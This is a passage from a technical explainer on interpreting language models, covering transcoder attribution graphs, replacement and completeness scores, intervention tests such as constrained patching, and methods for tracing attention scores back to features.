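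Ameisen and colleagues found that features in early layers mostly respond to particular words, features in late layers mostly promote particular outputs, and more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers. If other models resemble Qwen, errors are largest in the layers where a model does much of its abstract processing.

#### Larger dictionaries

Zhuo and colleagues also found that the CLT's FVU was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, and to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer. Doubling $m$ lowers the FVU by about 11% of its value, and doubling $k$ lowers it by about 9%.

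At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features or 200 times as many active ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate far beyond the fourfold range tested for each quantity. But they suggest that getting rid of error nodes by scaling alone would take a lot of compute, and a graph with 200 times as many active features would be unreadable.

### A good reconstruction may be a poor replacement

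The JumpReLU transcoder in the table has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more ways to reach the output without passing through an error node. The two measures can also rank transcoders differently because reconstruction error counts every part of the MLP's output equally, whether or not the model uses it.

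A small error can therefore change the model's prediction more than a large one. For example, suppose an MLP's output is (10, 1) and only the second coordinate affects the prediction. A reconstruction of (0, 1) leaves the prediction unchanged, even though the error has about 99% of the output's squared length.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a large gap of this kind in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They asked whether the model's own neurons could replace transcoders if only the most active ones, about 50 in each layer, were kept and the rest were set to zero. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons above an activation threshold did substantially worse than transcoders, both at reconstructing MLP outputs and at reproducing the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result on Google's Gemma 3 4B, where the remaining neurons had an FVU above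 100%, worse than predicting the average output every time.

They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders in place of the MLPs, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The neurons' FVU was still much higher than the transcoders'. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the same pattern in other models and concluded that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction but doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

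The comparison isn't entirely even, because the correction was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, while ordinary transcoders are trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. A transcoder with the same extra training might close the gap. Still, the result shows that a low reconstruction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the model's predictions.

#### Graphs made of neurons

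The neurons did less well on the replacement score, which measures influence within a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs on 30 prompts, with equal numbers of active units, from 10 to 100. Transcoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma models, scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. So a set of units can reproduce the model's predictions well when it replaces the MLPs and still have a mediocre replacement score.

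The same comparison shows that a graph can get a perfect replacement score of 1.0 by including every neuron, which leaves nothing for error nodes to hold. Such a graph would be far too large to read. A replacement score is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of active units, and it doesn't measure whether a person can interpret them. The texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, but the texts that activated it more weakly were less coherent. For specific two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

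#### Do all features count as explanations?

The scores count every feature as an explained part of the computation, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found a reason to doubt this. Across 13 open-source transcoders, many features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. These "neuron features" are a minority of the dictionary but made up around half of all feature activity in late layers.

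Few of the other features reappeared when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. These features also did little to help the transcoder match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input, and attribution graphs rely on that match. Many of them still correspond to recognizable concepts, but a different training run would have divided the same computation differently.

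Features with a close match in a second training run accounted for 30% of all activity in a dictionary of about 32,000 features, but only 14% in a dictionary of a million. Adding features therefore tends to raise the replacement score but makes less of the graph's content reproducible.

### What a high score leaves open

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track progress in training transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method works badly. They don't treat the scores as quantities to maximize for their own sake, and there are good reasons to limit the scores to these two uses.

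One problem with the scores is that absolute values ignore cancellation. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −5 to a target feature, and an error node contributes +1. The total is 1, exactly the error node's contribution, but the error node supplies only 1/11 of the absolute input, so the target counts as 91% explained. If instead two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 and a feature contributes +1, the errors cancel and the contributing feature determines the total, but the target counts as only 9% explained. Setting negative weights to zero doesn't fix this, and it also removes every case in which one feature suppresses another.

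The scores also don't account for activation thresholds. If a feature needs an input of 1 to become active and gets 0.9 from other features and 0.2 from an error node, it is 82% explained. Without the error node, though, it would be inactive and contribute nothing to the output.

An average replacement score can hide prompts with very low scores. The average over 100 prompts can be 0.62 even if five of them score 0.10, as long as the rest average about 0.65. The misspelled request for password-stealing software, where error nodes covered almost all of the important words, would hardly change an average over ordinary text. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completes correctly, so their averages also leave out graphs of the model making a mistake. An analyst relying on a particular graph needs that graph's score and also has to check whether the remaining errors feed into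 the step in question.

The most serious omission is features' influence on attention patterns. The matrix $A$ has no entries for this influence, so it is missing from both the explained part and the total. A replacement score of 0.62 therefore means that 62% of the influence in the graph is explained, not 62% of all the influence on the output.

The small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied have no MLPs and therefore no error nodes. With frozen attention patterns, every path leads back to a token, so both scores are 1.0 on every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt would not show how such a model found the name.

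The usual test prompts make this gap easy to overlook. Zhuo and colleagues exclude any prompt in which the correct next token has already appeared, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also use tokens that don't repeat. This is meant to avoid trivial predictions, but it also removes the simplest cases in which the model mainly has to find the right word to copy.

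## How can one test whether a graph has missed an important step?

To find influence for which the graph has no edge, an analyst has to change a feature in the original model and compare the response with the one the graph predicts. A replacement score can't reveal this influence. An experiment that holds the same quantities fixed as the graph will also miss the same steps.

### Constrained patching

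A simple way to change a feature is to multiply its activation by a factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution. Cross-layer transcoders complicate this because each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers. Suppose a feature contributes 1 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and in the original model the layer-3 contribution is caused by the one at layer 2. Removing the feature at layer 2 already lowers layer 3's output by 1. If the analyst also subtracts the feature's contribution at layer 3, that layer's output falls by 2 instead of 1.

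Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, compute the MLP output with the changed feature, $\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$.
3. Run the model again, with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values and all attention patterns fixed at their recorded values.
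4. Let the MLPs after the range respond normally, and compare the later features and the logits with their original values.

On the acronym prompt, reversing the features for one word at a time weakened the features for saying that word's initial, as the graph predicted. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA".

They also tested the graph for "36+59=" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that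 there are two paths, but the graph doesn't fully explain how the model gets the last digit.

An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to the change. This includes more of the indirect effects, but only as the transcoder represents them, and errors accumulate because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking edges. The *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default, according to Hanna and colleagues, so an analyst who wants to repeat the checks from the original case studies has to select constrained patching.

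### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a word. The edge from A to B is a linear calculation with fixed weights, and constrained patching with frozen attention repeats almost the same calculation in the original model. If the edge has a weight of 1.2 and the analyst flips the sign of A's activation, B's preactivation has to fall by about 2.4. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes "for free" and is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where B reads its input. The real test is whether C and the logit also change, because that depends on how the model's own MLPs respond.

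The range affects which of these knock-on effects can appear. For example, the "Analytics" features influence "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and later. If the range extends far beyond layer 13, the procedure also fixes the outputs of those layers, so the intermediate features cannot pass on the change.

For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that lowered the logit most. This is a sensible way to find an effect, but reporting the best of many attempts makes a confirmation more likely. They describe their validation as very coarse. They usually change several features at once and check only whether the later features and the output move in the right direction, although the graph gives a numerical prediction for every feature.

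Whatever range is chosen, a test that keeps attention patterns frozen cannot detect a feature's effect on where heads attend. The "match" feature in the earlier made-up example had only this kind of effect. Removing it with frozen patterns changes nothing, as the graph predicts, so the graph would pass the test even though the feature matters in the real model.

### How well do graphs predict the effects of interventions?

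Beyond the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues ran a test on 20 prompts. They removed every feature in each graph, using constrained patching over the layer where the feature reads its input and the next two, and recorded the change in later features. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the feature-to-feature influences in the graph was 0.72. This statistic compares rankings, so it would be 1 if the graph ordered all the effects correctly, even if it got their sizes wrong.

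Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse. In a similar comparison for the model's output, a feature's total influence predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did, and its activation was the weakest predictor of the three.

These results support using influence to decide which nodes to keep, but they are a weak test of whether a graph is complete. The influence measure ignores signs, so Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each change. A feature that suppresses another would still count as agreeing with a graph that shows it activating the other. Some of the correlation may also come from direct edges, which pass this test almost automatically.

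A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both versions of their 18-layer model and measured how the internal activations changed at each later layer. If $\delta$ is the change in the original and $\hat{\delta}$ the change in the replacement, two natural measures of agreement are

$$\cos(\delta, \hat{\delta}) = \frac{\delta \cdot \hat{\delta}}{\|\delta\|\,\|\hat{\delta}\|}, \qquad \text{normalized error} = \frac{\|\hat{\delta} - \delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2} .$$

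One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. These values are consistent with the replacement's response being the right size but pointing about 37 degrees away from the true one. Under these definitions, two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The discrepancies grew over later layers, gradually for the direction of the change and much more severely for its size. Larger dictionaries, which give better reconstructions and replacement scores, were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity as cross-layer ones and a lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their errors then built up somewhat faster. So a transcoder that explains more of the influence in a graph doesn't necessarily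 predict interventions better.

Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both models for this test, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the transcoder responds as the MLPs do when attention stays the same.

### What oversized interventions can hide

When Ameisen and colleagues added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally is. To suppress an active feature, they often had to multiply its activation by a negative factor. One possible reason is that these interventions left the error nodes unchanged, but there are others.

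An intervention can have a weak effect because constrained patching has a limited range. The analyst has to let some later layers run normally to have a response to test, so the intervention doesn't directly remove what the feature contributes to those layers. The effect can also be weak because several features often share a role. In the acronym graph, the group for saying "A" in the second position contains one feature, while the group for saying "D" in the first contains six. Reversing the single "A" feature had only a minor effect on the logit, but a factor of −5 had a visible one. This feature also acts mostly through the features for saying "DA", which get input from elsewhere too.

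Scaling a feature by a large factor can make a graph look more complete than it is. Suppose a feature adds 1.2 to a logit according to the graph, but removing it (a factor of 0) lowers the logit by only 0.3. A factor of −3 changes the feature's activation four times as much, so if the response is linear, it lowers the logit by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. That drop shows that the feature can affect the answer, but removing the feature still produces only a quarter of the predicted effect. A factor of 0 is therefore a more informative test than whatever factor changes the answer.

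Strong interventions also need a control, because they can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the proposed mechanism. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the features for planned words such as "accountant", they repeated the interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting the random features to zero occasionally made the correct article less likely, but multiplying them didn't make it more likely. Multiplying the planning features by 5 made the correct article more likely when that article was "an".

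### Finding a step hidden in error nodes

An intervention can also reveal steps that the transcoders failed to capture. Hanna and Ameisen compared full interventions, which let later features respond, with direct-effects interventions, which froze the model's other features. If an intervention works only when later features can respond, there must be an intermediate step. If the graph shows no such step, the step may be in the error nodes.

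Hanna and Ameisen applied this to Chinese measure words, which stand between a number and a noun and vary with the noun, so horses, birds and paintings each take a different one. The graphs for Qwen-3 models contained features for the planned noun and for measure words in general, but often none for the specific measure word. They suppressed the planning features on one prompt and added those from another. At best, this led the model to produce the other prompt's measure word in 52.2% of cases. When they froze the other features, the effect was about half as large.

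So part of the effect depends on later MLPs, which may include features for specific measure words that the transcoders missed. But the test doesn't establish that any particular graph is missing such features, because the features for measure words in general could also pass on some of the effect. The experiment used only ten prompts, and the results varied by measure word.

The same comparison is easier to explain for "a" and "an". Freezing the other features made the interventions much weaker, and the graphs already contain intermediate features for saying "a" or "an".

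### Comparing frozen and free attention

An analyst can look for a path through attention patterns by running the same intervention twice, once with the patterns frozen and once with the model recomputing them. Everything else, including the factor and the range of layers, should stay the same.

Suppose that removing a feature lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.4 with frozen attention patterns and by 1.5 with free ones. The difference of 1.1 depends on changes in attention, which the graph leaves out. It includes both the feature's influence through the QK circuit and an interaction between attention weights and values.

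An example with one attention head shows why. The head reads from one relevant position with an attention weight of 0.80, and the value there adds 2.5 to the logit per unit of weight. Removing the feature lowers the value to 2.0. If the attention pattern can change, removing the feature also lowers the weight to 0.25.

| Run | Weight | Value | Contribution to logit | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
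| Original | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.0 | |
| Feature removed, patterns frozen | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Feature removed, patterns free | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature kept, patterns copied from the free run | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.375 |

The last run changes only the attention weight, and the logit falls by 1.375. The free and frozen runs differ by only 1.1, because the value has also shrunk in both, so losing attention weight on it lowers the logit less. The 0.275 gap between these two figures is the interaction, and there is no unique way to divide it between the two paths. In a full model, later MLPs add further interactions because they respond to the combined change.

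Compensation by other heads can shrink the difference further. If another head starts reading from the same position when this one stops, and restores 0.9 of the lost logit, the fall in the free run is only 0.6. The difference is then 0.2, even though the feature strongly affects the first head. Kamath and colleagues dealt with this in their induction experiment by freezing the heads they weren't steering. An analyst can do the same here and free only the heads under study.

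A large difference is therefore good evidence that the graph has missed an important path, but a small one doesn't rule this out. The difference also depends on the factor used, because the softmax is nonlinear. A factor of −5 may redirect a head that would have barely responded to the feature's removal.

### How large is the missing share in practice?

Iterative, constrained and direct-effects patching in *circuit-tracer* differ in which MLP features can respond to a change, so these options don't by themselves provide the comparison involving attention that this question requires. But Hanna and colleagues built the library on a general tool for model interventions, so researchers can also change attention patterns and run the comparison themselves.

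Hanna and Ameisen came close to such a test in their study of rhyming couplets. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features for being near the end of a line become active late in the second line. These features appear to make attention heads read from the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound to rhyme with. On couplets the models had rhymed correctly, multiplying the near-end features by −5 reduced rhyming accuracy from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

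To check whether attention was responsible, they identified the five heads in each model whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed these features. They then left the features alone and moved those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token of the text, where it had gone when they suppressed the features. The models rhymed 20–30% more often than with the features suppressed, but still far less often than normal. If the 20–30% refers to percentage points, the change in attention alone reproduced more than half of the loss in accuracy.

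This matches the last row of the table, where the features stay the same and only the patterns change. It's good evidence that attention matters in this task, but it doesn't give the share for a feature at its normal strength. Hanna and Ameisen chose the heads after suppressing the features with a factor of −6, then moved all of those heads' attention on the end of the first line to other positions. Other heads could compensate or carry some of the same information.

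Neither this study nor Ameisen and colleagues' reports a comparison of frozen and free attention for transcoder features over a broad set of prompts, so neither gives a typical size for the attention share. Tanyel and Ayvaz made the closest broad measurement, but they replaced whole residual streams or changed trained directions, and neither intervention corresponds to removing a transcoder feature.

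A useful test would take a random sample of prompts and remove features at their normal strength, first with attention frozen and then with it free. It would need to include features without strong edges in the graph, since freezing attention is most likely to hide their effects. The full distribution of results would be more informative than the average, because a few prompts may depend almost entirely on attention.

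### A test with a known answer

One can also build a graph for a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a two-digit number greater than 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

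Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for this one prompt. It selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered each possible answer.

The graph did recover relevant features. Many connect the starting year to the final position, and several of the most influential promote large numbers. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" is most active in lists of dates, just before a later year. In one of these lists the year is in Roman numerals, so the feature doesn't depend only on digits. Goodfire found these features without the laborious experiments of the original study.

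But the match with the known mechanism was only partial. The numbers promoted by the neurons from the original study change with the starting year, but those promoted by some of the top transcoder features hardly change. The feature for "18" promotes numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other features are extremely narrow. One affects the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only when the starting year is 11. Goodfire compares such features to special-case lookups and suspects that other prompts would reveal many more of them.

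The graph also contained features with no clear counterpart in the known mechanism. One promotes even numbers after odd starting years and also responds to contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5. A third promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet was among the more influential features.

These differences don't prove that the graph missed a step. A transcoder may divide the same computation into different parts, and selecting features from several prompts might have given a cleaner picture. Goodfire chose the clearest and most interesting features by hand and didn't intervene on any of them. Goodfire's calculation also treats each feature in isolation, which may explain why some features affect the answers differently from what their most activating texts suggest.

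The task also favours transcoders, because MLPs do much of the computation. Goodfire analysed only features at the final position and didn't test how the model finds the starting year in the prompt. The "Aunt Sally" prompt is a better test of attention, because researchers already knew how induction heads find the name, and that step is missing from the graph.

### Warning signs in a published graph

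A reader who can't run these experiments can still look for signs of a missing step. One sign is a main path that leads directly from a word in the prompt to the prediction of the same word. Such a path may correctly show what the model copied, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that word. If the model is available, a simple check is to change the context. For example, the text could give the names of an aunt and an uncle, then end with "Aunt" in one version and "Uncle" in the other. If the predicted name changes but neither graph has a strong path from the last word, the step that selects the name is missing.

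Error nodes at the decisive positions are another warning sign, even when the graph's overall scores are good. One can check for them by finding the feature that seems to determine the answer and looking at its inputs. In the malware example, tracing back from the refusal features leads to error nodes, where the explanation stops.

Another test is to compare the graphs for two prompts that differ in one word and have opposite answers. Some numbers in the graphs will probably differ, since the logits do, but the main paths may start from the same words and look much alike. The reader can trace each answer back to the earliest feature that is active on only one prompt and check whether its inputs explain the difference, which they don't on the banana prompts.

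A graph may also have missed a step if a word that clearly matters to the task has almost no influence in it, like "National" in the acronym prompt. Replacing the word and running the original model shows whether the answer depends on it, though the replacement changes values as well as attention. If the answer changes, comparing runs with frozen and free attention can help show whether values or attention were responsible.

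## Can attention scores be traced back to features?

If an experiment shows that an answer depends on where a head attended, the analyst still has to find the features that made it attend there. Kamath and colleagues find them with head loadings and feature pairs, but their procedure loses linear effects through the MLPs. Other methods explain where heads attend without training any features, but they don't explain what the MLPs do.

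### From an edge to a list of feature pairs

The procedure uses a graph whose nodes are features of sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, with one autoencoder for each layer. For an edge between two positions, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute how much each attention head contributed to the edge (its head loading), and pick the heads with the largest loadings.
2. Split the attention score of each of these heads into products of a query-side and a key-side component, each of which is a feature, a bias or a reconstruction error.
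3. Rank the products by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

Many models normalize the stream before a head reads it. For these models, the analyst first has to pass the feature directions through a linear version of the normalization.

Only some of the products in step 2 pair two features. The rest involve a bias or an error. A product with a bias can still be informative, as with heads that tend to attend to names in any context, but a product with an error has no label. If the features capture 80% of what the head reads at each position, pairs of features account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. The unexplained share of a score can therefore be larger than the unexplained share of the stream at either position.

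The head loadings come from the edge itself. An edge between two features in adjacent layers is the sum of a part that passes through attention heads, a part that passes through the MLP, and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) A_h(p_s, p_t) ,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their decoder vectors, $O_h V_h$ the head's output-value matrix, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ the weight with which the head reads from the source's position at the target's. Each term of the sum is one head's loading.

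For example, take a source with activation 3 and a target with activation 2. One head has a decoder product of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8, so its loading is 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4.

This formula uses the target's decoder vector, whereas an edge in a transcoder graph uses the encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues treat an autoencoder's encoder only as a tool for inferring activations, since it doesn't correspond to any weights in a replacement model. As a result, the edges into a feature no longer add up to its preactivation, so the graph loses the main attraction of the local replacement model.

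### Why the graph needs features at every layer

An edge in a transcoder graph sums the contributions of every path through attention heads between two features, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The total takes little compute because a backward pass sums the paths as it goes, but separating the individual contributions takes a lot.

Kamath and colleagues mention that a search algorithm might find the few important paths. They instead tried three ways of placing features between the attention layers, so that no edge can pass through a chain of heads. Several heads in the same layer may still share an edge, but with 12 heads there are only 12 loadings to compute.

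#### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder imitates an attention layer in the way that an ordinary transcoder imitates an MLP. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe its three parts. An encoder computes feature activations at each position, an attention step moves them to other positions, and a decoder writes the result to the stream there. If feature $f$ has activation $a_{f,j}$ at position $j$, the amount that arrives at position $i$ is

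$$\tilde{a}_{f,i} = \sum_j \Big( c_{f,0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A_{h,ij} \Big)\, a_{f,j} .$$

The learned weight $c_{f,h}$ measures how much head $h$ carries feature $f$. The term with $\delta_{ij}$, which is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, lets a feature stay at the same position. Because the weights are the same on every prompt, an analyst can see from them which heads move a given feature. The patterns $A_h$ still come from the original model, so a multi-token transcoder alone doesn't explain them.

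Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with interpretable attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which only one head could carry each feature. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. This suggests that a single behaviour often involves several heads, so any one head's score would explain only part of it. The evidence is indirect, and they ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret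 in each head separately but clear in several heads together.

#### Autoencoders on attention outputs

Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and add their features to a transcoder graph. Jermyn and colleagues did this with cross-layer transcoders, and the new graphs showed the layer and position where an attention step took place. But the gain was smaller than they had expected, because the added features often resembled ones already in the graph or ones an analyst could have guessed.

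#### Autoencoders on the residual stream

The third way, used in the procedure above, puts an autoencoder on the whole residual stream at every layer and draws edges only between adjacent layers. Kamath and colleagues chose it because the other two methods accumulated error in the stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the attributions. An autoencoder on the stream avoids this build-up because it reconstructs the whole stream afresh at each layer.

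### What the extra features cost

The autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so the part of an edge that passes through an MLP is no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The procedure estimates this part from the gradient, which is the MLP's slope at the observed activations. If a neuron is just below its threshold, its slope may be zero even though a small extra input would switch it on. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be uninterpretable or valid only very close to the given prompt.

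Paths through the graph also become longer, so errors enter them at more points. In an 18-layer model, a path from a token to the output now has about 18 steps, compared with an average of 2.3 in the cross-layer transcoder graph for the Copenhagen prompt. On the "telephone" prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 with a graph whose nodes received about 20% of their input from errors. If errors supply the same share of the input at each of the 18 steps, that share has to stay below 3% to match this score (0.973^18 ≈ 0.61).

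Making attention visible can therefore leave more of the computation hidden in error nodes, as the rejected methods show directly. The World War II prompt is a less certain example. Error nodes hid the source of the "correct answer" feature in the new graph, but the new and old graphs use different dictionaries, so the published results don't show whether the added features made the problem worse.

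### From scores to attention weights

A list of feature pairs explains the score at one position, but the attention weight depends on the scores at all positions. Suppose a head attends to a name if there is one and otherwise to a pronoun. The name has a score of 8, the pronoun 4, and ten other tokens 0 each. The pronoun gets about 85% of the attention without the name and about 2% with it. The feature pairs for the pronoun can be identical in both texts, so they can't explain the difference. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads use such priority rules. Their case studies look at one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss these rules.

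The procedure gives feature pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, so information about competing positions is available. But Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter, so an analyst has to search for them by hand.

Word order causes another difficulty. Rotary position embeddings rotate the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions, so the score becomes

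$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j ,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two positions. The same pair of features can then attract attention at a distance of 2 and have little effect at a distance of 20. Kamath and colleagues explain their method for attention without such rotations, and expect that it extends to all the common variants they know of.

Because the number of pairs grows quadratically, the ranked list is readable only if a few pairs are much larger than the rest. Adding up all the pairs that contain a given feature gives one number per feature but hides what the feature matched with.

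Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the quadratic growth by learning features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. They call this QK diagonalization. They first tried pairs in which each side is a single direction, but struggled to bring the normalized error of the attention pattern down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. The method relied almost entirely on around 1,000 induction features, and adding more features didn't reduce the error.

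Some of the induction features were more specific than expected, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. But Jermyn and colleagues came to suspect that no reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can reproduce how heads determine where to attend. Luger and colleagues raise the related concern that even a head with a single behaviour may compare many dimensions at once, and that the field has little experience interpreting such comparisons.

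### One head across many texts

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool, to study what an attention head does beyond a single prompt. For any two positions in a text, it computes feature pairs in real time, both for the attention score and for what the head copies, using a dictionary of 10 million features.

An analyst starts with a plot of all the model's heads and picks one with an extreme value on some measure, such as the "induction score" (the average attention from a token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence). The analyst then reads the texts on which the head is most active, guesses what the head does, and checks the guess against the feature pairs.

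HeadVis also offers a quick check for whether a head does several unrelated things. It collects the query, key and output vectors from the token pairs with the largest outputs and plots them along their main directions of variation. For the head that measures line width, the points form separate clusters for line breaks, years and long words, while those for the "answer selection" head form one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues use these plots only to generate hypotheses, since a distinction the head uses may not show up in the plotted directions.

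Another function ranks all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens. The ranking revealed the earlier head that had written Zambian features at the word "a". A short search like this can connect two heads without a full graph if the analyst already has a good idea of where to look.

Luger and colleagues released the tool's interface as open source, with a demonstration on all heads of Gemma 3 1B and some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Users have to supply the software that computes the feature pairs for their own models. The release also leaves out the ranking of heads and the option to type in new sentences, two of the functions that made the odd-one-out head understandable.

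### Signals without a dictionary

Feature pairs depend on a trained dictionary, with all its errors. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University take their directions from the attention head itself. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which for a head's $W_{QK}$ has the form

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top , \qquad s_{i,j} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j) .$$

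Each query-side direction $u_k$ interacts with exactly one key-side direction $v_k$, so the number of terms can't exceed the head's dimension. In GPT-2 Small the limit is 64 terms, compared with thousands of possible feature pairs.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of the 64 terms usually determine the score. They studied GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They looked only at cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token. To separate signal from noise, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. This typically left 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three.

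The next step was to find out which earlier parts of the model had written along those directions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents a method for this, called attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC looks for the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace for which removing what those components wrote to that subspace would have changed how the head attended. To keep the calculation linear, it replaces the softmax with relative attention, a measure from Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* that compares the chosen token with the average of all the others.

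#### How ACC++ works

An average can hide a single strong competitor. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore work with the attention weight itself. Their improved method, ACC++, has four steps:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Write the residual stream at the attending position as the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs and the token's embedding.
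3. Project each of these outputs onto each of the directions $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributed to the attention weight. Then remove the candidates one by one, largest first, and recompute the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

A second run does the same for the key side with the directions $v_k$, and removes each candidate from every position that competes for attention. In GPT-2 Small, 118 components come before the tenth layer, so each run for that layer has 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates. This count grows only linearly with the number of components, because each candidate is paired with the whole residual stream on the other side.

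The estimate in step 4 uses integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along a path instead of taking it only at the end. Let $C_{c,j}$ be what candidate $c$ adds to the score of position $j$, and let $p(t)$ be the attention pattern when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The contribution of $c$ to the attention on position $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\, \Big( C_{c,s} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, C_{c,j} \Big)\, dt .$$

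Because the bracket accounts for competition between positions, a candidate that raises every position's score equally gets zero, and one that lowers a competing position's score gets credit. The path from $t = 0$, where attention is uniform, to $t = 1$ also passes through the region where the softmax is not yet saturated.

Suppose two signals each add 4 to one token's score, and the other 19 tokens have a score of 0. The token gets 99% of the attention. The slope at that point is almost zero, but integrated gradients assign 0.47 to each signal. Removing one signal leaves the token with 74% of the attention, so ACC++ also removes the other, which lowers the weight to 5%. Both signals therefore appear in the explanation.

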